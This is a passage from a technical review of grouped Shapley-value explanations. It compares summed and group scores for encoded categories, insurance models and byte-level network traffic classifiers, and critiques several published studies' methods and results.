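A revised version, *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2022), gives a numerical example. The model multiplies three measurements by the coefficients (1, 3, 5) in category *a*, (−5, −10, −8) in *b* and (6, 1, 0) in *c*. The categories are equally likely, and each measurement averages zero within every category. For an observation in category *a* with measurements 0.35, −1.61 and −0.11, the prediction is −5.03, against an average of 0. The category's summed score changed sign between dummy and one-hot encoding. Over 1,000 further observations,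 the summed scores were far from the true scores in almost every case, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot encoding.

This is an extreme case. The average prediction is zero in every category, so knowing only the category doesn't change the expected output, and all the category's credit comes from interactions with the measurements. The error measure also divides by the true score, which inflates the error whenever that score is close to zero.

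In a test closer to ordinary practice, Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest on marital status, type of employer, race and education from census records. It reached 86% accuracy. Across 5,000 people, switching from summed scores to group scores changed the ranking of the four features in 10% of cases. For one married local-government worker with a first-to-fourth-grade education, education was important under the summed score but unimportant under the group score. In the 2021 version, they computed both kinds of score with the TreeSHAP algorithm, which they found in the 2022 version to be inaccurate for correlated features. The 10% therefore doesn't measure how often either procedure is wrong.

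According to Amoukou and colleagues, TreeSHAP could handle an encoded category only by summing its columns' scores. They wrote their own estimator for tree models, which can score the columns together. It estimates *v*(*S*) by counting the training records that fall in the same ranges as *x* on the known columns. With five Gaussian features at a correlation of 0.7, the features' relative errors added up to 0.90 on average, against 3.31 for TreeSHAP. The new estimator was slower, taking 64 seconds to explain 1,000 census records instead of about 3.

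### Cars of two types at once

Under the marginal value function, splitting a category into separate columns also creates inputs that don't occur in the data. If the sedan column comes from one record and the sports-car column from another, the resulting car can have two types or none. Amoukou and colleagues' derivation sets the output to zero whenever more than one dummy column equals 1. A trained model has no such rule, so it returns whatever its fitted function gives.

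One version of the insurer's model uses only the sports-car column and the driver's age. A second version also checks that the sedan and SUV columns are 0. The two give the same prediction for every real car, but the summed marginal score for car type is 0.5 for the first and 0.556 for the second. The group score is 0.5 for both.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* calls adding up the scores of encoded columns a "common misconception" and proves that Owen values give the right total. Copying all of a category's columns from one record always produces a valid category, so the encoded model has the same marginal value function as the original model as long as each category's columns are copied together. The group scores therefore equal the original Shapley values, and the Owen values of a category's columns add up to its group score. The proof covers any number of categories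 at once and does not require the model to be a tree.

The Owen values of the sedan, SUV and sports-car columns are 0, 0 and 0.5 for the insurer's first model, and 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25 for the second. Both sets add up to 0.5, so impossible cars affect only the split within the category. That split could show which part of an address a model relies on when the features are bytes, but it is rarely of interest for car type, because few people need to know how much of a sports car's score comes from its not being a sedan. The group score alone is usually enough for a category.

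### Encodings that change the model

One-hot and dummy encoding are reversible, but many common encodings discard information. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of encoding can change the scores of age and race. They used 2018 census survey data from Virginia to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 (8 features, 46,144 people) and whether a person had public health insurance coverage (16 features, 25,524 people). They trained boosted trees with one-hot encoded categories and summed the scores of the race columns to get one score for race.

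In the first set of experiments, they changed the encoding and retrained the model each time. Sorting ages into buckets made age look less important, especially with few buckets. With 5 or 10 buckets, age moved by as much as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places. They also replaced the four race categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) with one category against the rest. The average score for race fell whichever category they singled out.

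The income data has eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts encoded columns separately. A feature whose score drops slightly can then fall behind many columns that all belong to one categorical feature, such as occupation. If each categorical feature had a single score, age could move by at most seven places.

The second set of experiments kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. For one person, replacing exact age with the median of one of 12 equal-width buckets reduced the weight of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first place to fifth. Hwang and colleagues then used an optimiser to search for bucket boundaries that would push age as far down the ranking as possible, as a dishonest company might before an audit. They required the scores to add up to the model's original decision at least as often as with equal-width buckets.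 With two buckets, the scores matched that decision for 88.6% of people in the income data and 94.4% in the insurance data. Merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero in the insurance data, and the scores still matched the original decision for 98% of people. Matching the decision is a weak check, because scores can add up to the model's decision while crediting the wrong features.

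Group scores would not prevent most of these changes. Age is a single column, so there is nothing to group, and no attribution method can separate two race categories once they share a column. If a retrained model uses age differently, its scores should also differ. For this reason, Amoukou and colleagues limit their invariance result to a fixed model and a reversible encoding. Hwang and colleagues did not compare summed and group scores for the same columns, so their results are a warning about encodings in general, not direct evidence against summing.

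### When the sum equals the group score

In their paper on groupShapley, which is their name for the group score, Jullum and colleagues give two conditions that together make the summed score correct. The first is that the model adds up across groups, meaning that it has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}f_i(x_{G_i})$$

where each *fᵢ* uses only the columns of group *Gᵢ*. Columns may interact freely within a group but not across groups. The second condition is that the groups are independent of one another, although columns within a group may be strongly correlated. Both scores then equal *fᵢ*(*x_{Gᵢ}*) − E[*fᵢ*(*X_{Gᵢ}*)], which is the group's part of the prediction minus its average.

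The proof first shows that *v*(*S*) is a sum of one term per group, and that each term depends only on which of that group's columns are known. A column's contribution is therefore the same whatever is known about the other groups. When all the columns arrive in random order, the columns within each group also arrive in random order, so each column gets the score it would get if *fᵢ* were the whole model. Those scores add up to *fᵢ*(*x_{Gᵢ}*) − E[*fᵢ*(*X_{Gᵢ}*)]. If the group arrives as a block, it changes *v* by exactly that amount whenever it arrives, so its group score equals the sum of its column scores.

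Jullum and colleagues use the conditional value function throughout. For the marginal function, the first condition is enough. If the model adds up across groups, then

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(x_{S\cap G_i},X_{G_i\setminus S})\bigr]$$

Each term still depends only on the known columns of its own group, however strongly the groups are correlated, so the rest of the proof works as before. Under the conditional function, a known column in one group can change what we expect from another group unless the groups are independent.

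Summing is therefore exact for some common models. A linear regression without interactions across groups meets the first condition, so we can add up its marginal scores by group. A logistic regression also meets it if the scores explain the log-odds, but not if they explain the probability, because converting log-odds to a probability makes all the columns interact.

### How large the gap becomes

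Jullum and colleagues ran three simulations with ten Gaussian features to see what happens when the conditions fail. They sorted the features either into five pairs or into three groups with four, four and two features. For 100 test records, they computed the summed and group scores from the true conditional distributions and averaged the absolute difference between the two scores over the groups. They scaled every model so that its predictions had a standard deviation of 1.

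The first simulation used linear models, with and without products of two features, and correlations from 0 to 0.9 between all features. Products across groups did not create a gap between the summed feature scores and the group scores, but correlation did. The gap was larger for the three big groups than for the five pairs, and Jullum and colleagues suggest this may be because sums over more features vary more.

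A smaller case shows how the gap grows with correlation. Let *f* = *x*₃, with the first two columns grouped and a correlation of *ρ* between every two columns. The pair has no effect on the model but gets credit under the conditional function because it helps to predict *x*₃. Its group score is

$$\frac{\rho\,(x_1+x_2)}{2(1+\rho)}$$

and its summed score is larger by a factor of 1 + *ρ*/3. The difference is 3% at a correlation of 0.1, 10% at 0.3 and 30% at 0.9. For weakly correlated groups, then, the choice between the two scores can matter very little.

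The second simulation replaced the linear terms with cosines and used interactions of the form *ab* + *ab*² + *a*²*b*. Without interactions across groups, the gap again grew with correlation. With cross-group interactions, Jullum and colleagues report a large gap even for independent features, and it did not grow with correlation. But the exact gap for independent features is zero, because each interaction involves only two columns and both scores split such an interaction evenly. The reported gap must come from the calculation, which estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws, or from a difference between the printed model and the one they ran, so it is not evidence that non-linear interactions between two columns make the two scores differ.

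In the third simulation, the correlation within groups stayed at 0.87 while the correlation between groups rose from 0 to 0.9. The gap was small when the groups were weakly correlated with each other, despite the strong correlation within them. With three groups, the gap grew each time the correlation between groups increased. With five pairs, it grew only when that correlation was strong. This fits the theorem, which puts no limit on dependence within a group.

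### Car insurance in three groups

Jullum and colleagues applied group scores to a public dataset of 10,302 car insurance customers with 23 features. A random forest of 500 trees predicted whether a customer had made a claim. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.815 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273. They sorted the features into three groups by meaning:

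- *Personal information*: age, education, income, job, years in the job, home value, marital status, gender, single parenthood, children at home, children who drive, distance to work, and whether the customer lives in a city.
- *Track record*: recent claims, penalty points, licence revocations and time as a customer.
- *Car information*: the car's value, age and type, and whether it is red.

Three groups form only 8 coalitions, whereas 23 separate features form about 8.4 million. The data mixes numbers and categories, so Jullum and colleagues estimated the conditional value function with conditional inference trees, which split the records by statistical tests and can use categories without encoding them. They explained the predictions for four customers:

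| Customer | Main group scores |
|---|---|
| Single mother of four, two of whom drive; SUV; 27 miles to work; one claim and three penalty points | Personal information raises the predicted risk most |
| Father of two, aged 37; one claim, a revoked licence and ten penalty points | Track record raises the risk considerably |
| Married doctor, aged 60; red sports car; three claims | Track record raises the risk, and so does the car to some extent; personal information lowers it |
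| Woman aged 50 with a PhD; minivan; 42 miles to work; no claims | All three groups lower the risk |

The results are plausible, but they were not checked in any other way. Jullum and colleagues did not compute summed scores for these customers, so the example cannot show that group scores explain the predictions better than summed scores do.

It also shows how easily a reader can read too much into a group score. The personal information group contains at least 13 features, and its score doesn't show which of them raised or lowered the predicted risk. Jullum and colleagues find the first customer's high score for this group unsurprising, given her commute and her two young drivers. But the fourth customer drives even farther to work, and personal information lowers her predicted risk. Her commute may have raised it while her age, education or job lowered it by more, or the model may hardly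 use distance.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas acknowledge the loss of detail in a later workshop paper, *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*. They consider it a strength in most situations because it keeps explanations simple and directs attention to the bigger picture. A user interested in a few features can leave them ungrouped. For instance, the insurer could make distance to work a fourth player, though this would also change the other groups' scores.

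The workshop paper has another example, a model that predicts inflammatory bowel disease from gene activity. The explanation covers 4,834 genes in 23 predefined sets. Adding up separate scores would be impractical because every gene would need a score first. Even 23 groups were too many for an exact calculation, so Jullum and colleagues sampled 5,000 coalitions.

### Group scores in software

The R package *shapr* computes group scores directly. In the version that Jullum and colleagues describe, 1.0.8, the user passes the main function, `explain()`, a list of groups with the column names in each. By default, the package evaluates every coalition if there are five groups or fewer. With more groups, it adds coalitions in rounds until the estimated error is small enough. The companion Python package, *shaprpy*, also supports groups.

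Their example uses a model that predicts daily bike rentals from seven features in three groups: time, temperature and other weather. For one day, the model predicts about 1,290 rentals, compared with an average of 4,537. Time and temperature together lower the prediction by about 3,490, and the other weather features raise it by about 250.

Users of *shapr* don't have to define a group for an encoded category if they fit the model through the R package *workflows*. The encoding then becomes part of the model, and *shapr* treats the original category as a single player. A user who wants marginal scores can choose *shapr*'s independence option, although Jullum and colleagues recommend against it for correlated data.

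### The case for each score

Jullum and colleagues object to summed scores mainly because they are not Shapley values of the game in which the groups are the players. That is correct, but a summed score is still a total of proper Shapley values from the game in which the columns are the players, so the objection is decisive only if the groups are the right players.

Summing also has practical advantages. An insurer that has stored SHAP scores for past quotes can add them up by group without running the model again. It can't get group scores from the stored scores, because the workshop paper notes that no general formula converts column scores into group scores. The insurer also keeps the column scores, so it can answer a customer who asks about her commute. Summed scores also stay consistent when the groups change. If the insurer merges track record and car information, the new summed score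 is the total of the two old ones and the score for personal information stays the same, which is not generally true of group scores.

Owen values keep some of the detail, but they require a new calculation. A column's Owen value can also change if the insurer groups the columns differently.

The case for the group score is strong for an encoded category. Car type was one feature before the analyst split it into columns, so it has its own Shapley value. The group score recovers that value, while the sum of the column scores can differ from it, and the detail lost by grouping the columns is rarely useful. Personal information is different because income, age and distance to work were separate features from the start. There is no original score for the sum to match, and the detail lost by grouping may be what a customer wants to know.

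## Traffic classifiers that read raw bytes

Like car type in the insurance examples, an IP address is one thing stored in several columns, but its parts can also matter separately, as age and income do. In 192.0.2.17, the first three bytes may identify a network, and the last byte a machine on that network. Researchers who explain trained traffic classifiers have mostly scored bytes, and their results often omit the address because they blanked it out before training.

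### How a packet becomes the model's input

Deep Packet, a convolutional network that classifies packets one at a time, takes the simplest input, a row of bytes. Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) studied an open-source version of it in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification*. They removed the Ethernet header (which carries hardware addresses), set the IP addresses to zero, and cut or padded every packet to 1,500 bytes. The network processes these bytes much as an image classifier processes pixels.

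Newer classifiers turn each unit of the input, which can be one byte or several, into a vector and add information about its position. *Traffic-CBM* (Jin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses two-byte tokens, 63 for each of the first five packets in a flow. YaTC arranges the bytes in a square and cuts the square into patches, as some image models do. *NetMamba+* (Tongze Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes 80 header bytes and 240 payload bytes from each of the first five packets and cuts the resulting row of 1,600 bytes into consecutive strides of equal length.

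The stride length determines which fields end up in the same unit. For an IPv4 header without options, followed by a TCP header, the fields fall as follows, counting from 1:

| Field | Bytes | Two-byte stride | Four-byte stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | 3–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Time to live | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Protocol | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Source address | 13–16 | 7 and 8 | 4 |
| Destination address | 17–20 | 9 and 10 | 5 |
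| Source port | 21–22 | 11 | 6 |
| Destination port | 23–24 | 12 | 6 |
| TCP flags | 34 | 17 | 9 |
| TCP window size | 35–36 | 18 | 9 |

An explanation that scores strides is a grouped explanation, whether or not anyone chose the groups for that purpose. Two-byte strides keep each port whole but split each address in half, while four-byte strides preserve each address but merge the two ports.

Tongze Wang and colleagues argue for strides over square patches because a patch combines bytes from different rows. If 1,600 bytes form a 40-by-40 square, the first byte of the source address sits directly above byte 53, which is unrelated to it. They add that two-byte strides match the size of the port, total length and window size fields. Their experiment only weakly supports this argument. Switching from strides to patches lowered accuracy on three datasets, by at most 2.3 percentage points, and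 raised it slightly on two. The comparison also seems to have tested four-byte strides, since they list a stride length of four and an input of 401 vectors, which matches 400 four-byte strides plus one vector for the whole flow.

When Tongze Wang and colleagues removed all header bytes, accuracy fell by between 14.9 and 47.5 points on the five datasets. Removing all payload bytes slightly raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it by at most 2.3 points on the other two. Addresses and ports can't explain the difference, because the researchers had already masked them.

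To see which parts of the header mattered, they computed the adjusted mutual information between each two-byte stride and the label. This measures how closely two variables are related, corrected for chance. Strides 2, 5, 17 and 18 stood out, which they attribute to total length, protocol, TCP flags and window size. But stride 5 also contains the time to live, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through, so the protocol number may not account for all of that stride's score. The measure is computed from the dataset without a classifier, so it can't show which of these fields the trained model used.

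### Maps of important bytes

Garcia and colleagues explained Deep Packet's predictions with gradient saliency, which scores each byte by the slope of the predicted class's output with respect to that byte. They displayed the scores byte by byte and did not add them up by field. When they averaged the scores over the packets of a flow, the highest were in the header, both for correctly classified file transfers and for chats and e-mails that Deep Packet mistook for file transfers.

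The network labelled one e-mail packet as file transfer with 99% confidence. The highest scores for that packet were at the position of the IP addresses, even though those bytes were zero in every packet. The scores more likely come from the attribution method, which uses the slope to measure how the network's output would change if a byte moved away from zero. The network was never trained on a packet in which those bytes were anything else. Garcia and colleagues speculate that the network had learned to associate the zeros with file transfer, but zeros that appear in every class can't help to tell the classes apart.

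Other methods would have given the addresses no credit. Integrated gradients multiplies the slope by the difference between the byte and its baseline, and with an all-zero baseline that difference is zero here. Marginal Shapley values would also be zero, because copying an address from another packet would replace zeros with zeros.

A byte map is also easy to misread. Garcia and colleagues found a high score on the first byte after the Ethernet header and identified that byte as the congestion notification, which would mean the classifier was responding to how busy the link was. In IPv4, however, the first byte holds the version and header length, and the congestion notification is two bits of the second byte. If they reported the position correctly, the high score belongs to a byte that hardly varies between packets.

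They followed up the maps by removing the payload as a unit, cutting each packet to its first 60 bytes and retraining the network. The new traffic-type model was 22 times faster and 11 times smaller, and its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 2%. Only the score for chat fell, from 0.37 to 0.32. The cut can leave some payload, because a basic IP header and TCP header together take up only 40 bytes. Still, the result shows that a classifier needs little or none of the payload for this task, though it doesn't prove that the original network didn't use it.

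### Learned masks

Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025), in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, introduced Traffic-Explainer, which searches for a small set of bytes that is enough to preserve a prediction. It gives each unit *j* of the input a mask value *Mⱼ* and multiplies the unit's vector by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on *Mⱼ*. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

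$$\alpha_1\max\bigl(0,\lVert M\rVert_1-B\bigr)-\alpha_2\log P(c\mid\hat X)$$

where $\hat X$ is the masked input, *c* is the class that the classifier originally predicted, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ set the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises masks whose values add up to more than a budget *B*, and the second rewards masks that keep the predicted class probable. The classifier itself stays fixed. The search takes about two seconds per flow, and the units with the highest mask values form the explanation.

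Because all the mask values change together, the method can find bytes that matter only in combination. But it doesn't divide the prediction among the bytes, so a sum of mask values, such as the total over an address, has no clear meaning.

Ponraj and colleagues tested the explanations on four public datasets of application traffic. They kept only the top-ranked 5% of bytes and counted the predictions that stayed the same, then removed those bytes and counted the predictions that changed:

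| Ranking method | Predictions preserved when only the top 5% remain | Predictions changed when the top 5% are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-Explainer | 92–98% | 71–87% |
| LIME | 68–95% | 21–69% |
| Gradient saliency | 32–69% | 13–50% |
| SHAP | 10–44% | 0% |
| Random | 14–42% | 2–5% |

The right-hand column interprets the removal measure based on the results rather than its written definition. Ponraj and colleagues define the measure as the share of predictions that stay the same, but by that definition, removing a random 5% of bytes would have changed at least 95% of predictions, which seems implausible.

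The SHAP row probably reflects a fault in the setup. SHAP's results were identical whether the explanation contained 1%, 5% or 10% of the bytes, and removing the bytes it chose never changed a prediction, while removing random bytes sometimes did. LIME is a more meaningful comparison, though the first test favors Traffic-Explainer over it. Traffic-Explainer chooses bytes by how well they preserve the prediction when the rest are masked, and that test measures almost the same thing.

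The best-known finding is that 5% of the bytes, given as about ten of 256, account for more than half of the application predictions. (Five percent of 256 is closer to 13.) The experiments appear to have scored byte values wherever they occur in the flow, rather than positions in a packet. A byte has 256 possible values, and Ponraj and colleagues store each explanation as a list of 257 scores, which matches those values plus a padding symbol. Flows in one of the datasets average about 4,200 bytes, so 5% of the positions would be about 210, not ten. However, the paper describes a mask with an entry for every position.

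If so, the method groups bytes from different fields. In a flow from 192.0.2.17, the third byte of the address would share its score with every other byte with the value 2, including any in a port number or the encrypted payload, so adding the scores for 192, 0, 2 and 17 would not give a score for the address. Ten byte values could also cover far more than ten positions, especially if one of them is 0, which is common in headers.

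Ponraj and colleagues report that bytes 0, 1 and 9 are crucial for recognising chat, but in this example too it is unclear whether the numbers are byte positions or byte values. Byte 9 is the protocol number if positions are counted from the start of an IPv4 header, but a byte with the value 9 could appear anywhere.

Traffic-Explainer can also score pairs of bytes by masking the attention between them. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different units. Keeping the top 5% of pairs preserved 94% to 99% of predictions. Removing them changed 37% to 75% of predictions, fewer than removing the top single bytes did on each of the four datasets, possibly because many pairs carry overlapping information and the classifier can make the same prediction without a particular set of them. A pair score could show that the classifier combines the third and fourth bytes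 of an address, but a four-byte address contains six pairs, and the method has no rule for combining their scores into one score for the address.

In another experiment, Ponraj and colleagues explained classifiers that predict which country a flow comes from. When they exchanged the top 10% of bytes between flows from different countries, the predictions tended to move to the other country, even for two classifiers that were not used to choose the bytes. They conclude that the bytes are causal features of each country's traffic. The exchange shows that the bytes influence all three classifiers, but classifiers trained on the same data can learn the same accidental pattern, such as a link between a country and the phones used to collect its traffic.

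### Scores for fields and types of input

Work on larger units began with Nascita, Montieri and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling MIMETIC*. Their classifier identifies mobile apps from two types of input, payload bytes and a sequence of header values. They explained it with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, and reported the importance of each type of input and of smaller subsets, such as the TCP window size and the server name that a device sends when it opens an encrypted connection. Deep SHAP scores every input value separately, so the score for the server name combines the scores of its bytes and doesn't come from removing the whole name. Summing the scores, unlike averaging them, favours long fields.

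A later study from the same group, *XAI for Interpretable Multimodal Architectures with Contextual Input in Mobile Network Traffic* (2024), added a third type of input, information about other connections active at the same time. Including it improved performance, but its importance score was lower than those of the payload and the header sequence. These results are compatible because the performance gain is the difference between including and omitting the whole input, while the importance score concerns how much a model with all three inputs relies on this one. Within the payload, some byte ranges mattered more than others, and within the header sequence, payload length mattered most.

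In *Analyzing the Impact of Encryption on Traffic Classification through Explainable AI*, Di Monda, Nascita and colleagues (2025) both scored the individual bytes of a field and removed the whole field. Their classifier reads the first 512 payload bytes of a connection and the size, direction, timing and window size of its first ten packets, but not IP addresses. They held the packet sequence at its baseline, applied integrated gradients to the payload, and displayed a score for each byte. They did not sum the scores by field, although this is legitimate with integrated gradients.

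In the payload of one Zoom connection, some bytes of the server name, www3.zoom.us, each had up to 6% of the total score. The earlier bytes raised the score for Zoom, while those at the end of the name lowered it. Di Monda and colleagues attribute the decrease to an ending that several apps share. Summing over the server name would partly cancel these positive and negative scores.

Di Monda and colleagues then removed the server name in three ways. The F1 score was 82.28% with the original input. Replacing the name with random bytes lowered the score by 0.62 points, and cutting out the name and its surrounding structure made almost no difference. Padding the name to 255 random bytes, to imitate the planned encryption of this field, lowered the score by 3.49 points.

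The differences arise because the classifier reads only the first 512 bytes. Cutting the name out brings in bytes from the server's reply, which can make up for the loss. Padding the name pushes other informative bytes past the limit, so much of the 3.49-point drop may come from losing those bytes rather than the name. Removing a whole unit does not isolate its effect if the removal shifts the rest of the input.

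Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by building the groups into their classifier, Traffic-CBM. It condenses its input into 18 numbers, each computed from a fixed part of the data. Six come from flow statistics, four from the packet sequence, five from the bytes of individual packets, and three from the front, middle and back of the packets taken together. They removed these numbers directly, without adding up any byte scores. On one dataset, removing the five most important lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 13.4%, while removing the five least important lowered it only to 95.5%.

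Jin and colleagues also checked the timing number against real traffic by changing the gaps between packets in six flows, three for which the number was important and three for which it was not. At a moderate level of change, the classifier's confidence fell by 0.41 in the first set and by 0.02 in the second. Six flows are too few to establish how reliable the scores are in general. The byte groups don't follow header fields, and the researchers removed the addresses and ports before training, so the method provides no address score.

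### When the address identifies the host

Developers remove addresses because a classifier can use them as a shortcut. If one laptop made all the video calls in a dataset, a classifier can label packets as video by recognising the laptop's address. Its accuracy will look high as long as the test data come from the same laptop. Two studies from 2026 examined how often traffic datasets allow this shortcut.

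Chuyi Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, encoded each address as a single 32-bit integer. For example, 192.0.2.17 becomes 192 × 256³ + 0 × 256² + 2 × 256 + 17 = 3,221,226,001. They then ranked packet fields by their adjusted mutual information with the label, without training a classifier:

$$\mathrm{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

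Here *I* is the mutual information between the field and the label, *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each, and the expectation is the average *I* over random shuffles of the labels. The correction matters for addresses because a field with thousands of different values can seem informative by chance.

Encoding the address as one number can reveal associations that separate bytes miss. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of packets from four hosts:

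| Host | Traffic |
|---|---|
| 10.0.0.1 | Video |
| 10.0.0.2 | Chat |
| 10.0.1.1 | Chat |
| 10.0.1.2 | Video |

Each value of the third byte occurs equally often with video and chat, and so does each value of the fourth, so no single byte has any mutual information with the label, although the whole address determines the label. Grouping bytes into two-byte strides would also capture this pattern, because the third and fourth bytes share a stride. It would miss the same pattern in the second and third bytes, which fall in different strides.

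The same can happen between fields. The label may depend on which source contacts which destination, even if neither address is informative by itself. Chuyi Wang and colleagues assume that any field a model uses as a shortcut must have some mutual information with the label, but a field that matters only in combination with others has none by itself.

The addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks: classifying VPN traffic, malware and encrypted apps. To measure the effect on accuracy, fields were masked in the data for NetMamba, the version of NetMamba+ that uses only bytes, and for a decision tree. Setting the addresses and ports to zero lowered NetMamba's accuracy by between 1.4 and 10.3 points on six datasets. Replacing them with random values, kept consistent within each connection, lowered it by between 0.7 and 13.5 points. The source and destination addresses and ports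 were always masked together, so the results don't separate the effect of the addresses from that of the ports. The flows were also divided into training and test sets at random, so the same hosts could appear in both, and an address learned in training could help in the test.

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied this overlap, the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and the test data, from 0% to 100%. With all fields visible, accuracy rose by 33 points for a linear classifier and by 32 points for ET-BERT, a transformer that reads packet bytes. After they masked the hardware addresses, IP addresses, ports and packet numbers, the gain was only about 8 points. Most of the benefit of repeated hosts therefore came through these identifiers. The remaining gain may come from other traces of a host, such as its usual window size.

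To analyze individual fields, Yu and colleagues wrote each packet as text, with tokens that pair a field's name with its value. They measured, among other things, how often each field ranked in the top five across four importance methods and how much a linear classifier's F1 score changed when it was retrained without the field. On a dataset of encrypted web traffic, the source address was in the top five in 92% of runs, and removing it lowered the F1 score by 22.4 points. The destination address was in the top five in 67% of runs, but removing it raised the F1 score by 0.4 points.

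Yu and colleagues rightly do not treat this analysis as an explanation of the classifiers that read bytes, because the text and byte versions of a packet are different inputs to different models. A linear classifier that treats each address as a single token can't apply what it learned about 192.0.2.17 to 192.0.2.18, but a byte-based model can, because the two addresses share three bytes. On two of the three datasets, the byte-based models also classify the first five packets of a flow together, while the text classifier handles each packet separately. The field analysis can show that a dataset links addresses to labels and that a linear classifier benefits from the link, but not whether ET-BERT uses the link in the same way.

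For the byte-based models, Yu and colleagues changed the address bytes directly. They set all the address bytes to zero, either in the test data alone or in both the training and the test data. The table shows the resulting F1 scores, averaged over classes:

| Model and dataset | Original addresses | Zeroed in test data only | Zeroed in training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT, encrypted web traffic | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
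| YaTC, malware and ordinary apps | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba, malware and ordinary apps | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 and 13 points when the addresses were zeroed only in the test data, but lost nothing when they trained without them. Giving each flow made-up addresses instead of zeros had much the same effect. The test-only drop therefore combines the model's use of the address with the effect of an unfamiliar kind of input, so it doesn't measure how much information the address adds to the other fields.

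ET-BERT recovered only part of its loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that it needed information in the addresses, that zeroed addresses don't suit its earlier training on unlabelled traffic, or both.

An attribution method that removes the address from a trained model's input tests the model without retraining it, as in the test-only column. A high group score can accurately describe how the current model responds, even when a retrained model would do just as well without the address.

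### Using field scores and byte maps in an audit

An auditor can test whether a classifier complies with a rule against using IP addresses by removing or replacing each address as a unit. With a byte map, the auditor would have to decide how to combine the address's four scores, and a sum would tend to rank the address above shorter fields. Four low scores would not show that the classifier ignores the address, because the method may have missed the bytes' joint effect, as single-byte mutual information does for the four hosts above.

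Field scores also remain comparable when a field moves. Di Monda and colleagues averaged their byte scores over many connections of the video-calling app Webex. For connections that used older versions of the encryption protocol, the typical score was close to zero at nearly every position. They think this is probably because fields such as the server name start at different positions in different connections, so their scores don't line up. A program that first located the server name in each connection could have averaged the name's score regardless of position. This matters less for IPv4 addresses, which are always in the same place in the header.

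A byte map is more useful once the auditor knows that the classifier uses the address. As with models A and B for Rule 2, byte scores can suggest whether the classifier recognises a whole network or one machine on it, which a single score for the whole address can't. This result needs checking, because most methods compute byte scores from altered addresses. The auditor could check it by testing the classifier on real packets from other machines on the same network.

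A byte map can also draw attention to parts of the input that nobody thought to define as a field, such as padding or the point where a packet is cut off. In Deep Packet, for example, the high scores on the zeroed addresses revealed a problem with the explanation, though they were not evidence that the network used addresses. A list of fields that left out those addresses would have hidden the problem.

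## Intrusion detectors explained with grouped header fields

Some explanation methods for security software keep a coefficient for every column but take the groups into account when computing it, so an auditor doesn't always have to choose between a field score and a byte map. These methods fit a linear model around the prediction, as LIME does, but add a penalty that pushes related columns towards similar coefficients or removes them from the explanation together.

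### Neighbouring bytes in machine code

In *LEMNA* (2018), Guo, Mu and colleagues used such a penalty to explain a neural network that finds where functions begin in compiled programs. The network reads up to 200 bytes of machine code and estimates how likely a function is to start at each byte. Several bytes in a row often form one instruction. In programs compiled without optimisation, 95% of functions begin with 55 89 e5 (in hexadecimal), where 55 is one instruction and 89 e5 is the next. The meaning of e5 depends on the 89 before it, so these two bytes are related much as the bytes of an address are.

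LEMNA therefore limits the differences between neighbouring coefficients, a technique called the fused lasso. For a single linear model, it solves

$$\min_\beta\sum_i(y_i-\beta^\top x_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j=2}^{M}|\beta_j-\beta_{j-1}|\le S$$

where *xᵢ* is a perturbed copy of the input, *yᵢ* is the network's output for it, and *βⱼ* is the coefficient of byte *j*. The constraint favours flat stretches with few jumps. For example, the coefficients (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) have a total change of 0.3, while (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0) have a total change of 0.9. This suits machine code because instructions vary in length and can start anywhere, so an analyst can't list the groups in advance without first decoding the program. The fused lasso needs only the order of the bytes.

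LEMNA fits a mixture of six such linear models, because a network's output can be highly nonlinear near the input, and takes its scores from the model that fits best there. With 500 perturbed copies per input, its typical error in reproducing the network's output was 0.010 to 0.020, compared with 0.153 to 0.178 for LIME. When Guo and colleagues erased the five highest-ranked bytes of each sequence, at most 25% of the sequences kept their original label. When they left only those five bytes in place and filled the rest with random values, 85% to 90% of the sequences kept their label. LIME did worse on both tests.

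These results don't show that the fused lasso was responsible. Guo and colleagues also explained a classifier of malicious PDF files, whose 135 features are largely independent. There they set *S* to 10,000 instead of 0.0001, which practically removes the constraint. LEMNA's error was still only 0.026, compared with 0.118 for LIME, so the mixture of models probably accounts for that gain. For machine code, they report almost identical results for thresholds of 0.0001 and 0.001, but none for a loose threshold.

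The threshold is also puzzlingly tight. The constraint limits the total change in the coefficients along the whole sequence, so with *S* at 0.0001, no two of the 200 coefficients can differ by more than 0.0001. If Guo and colleagues applied the formula as printed, LEMNA's ranking of the bytes depends on tiny differences between coefficients.

### Header columns that exclude each other

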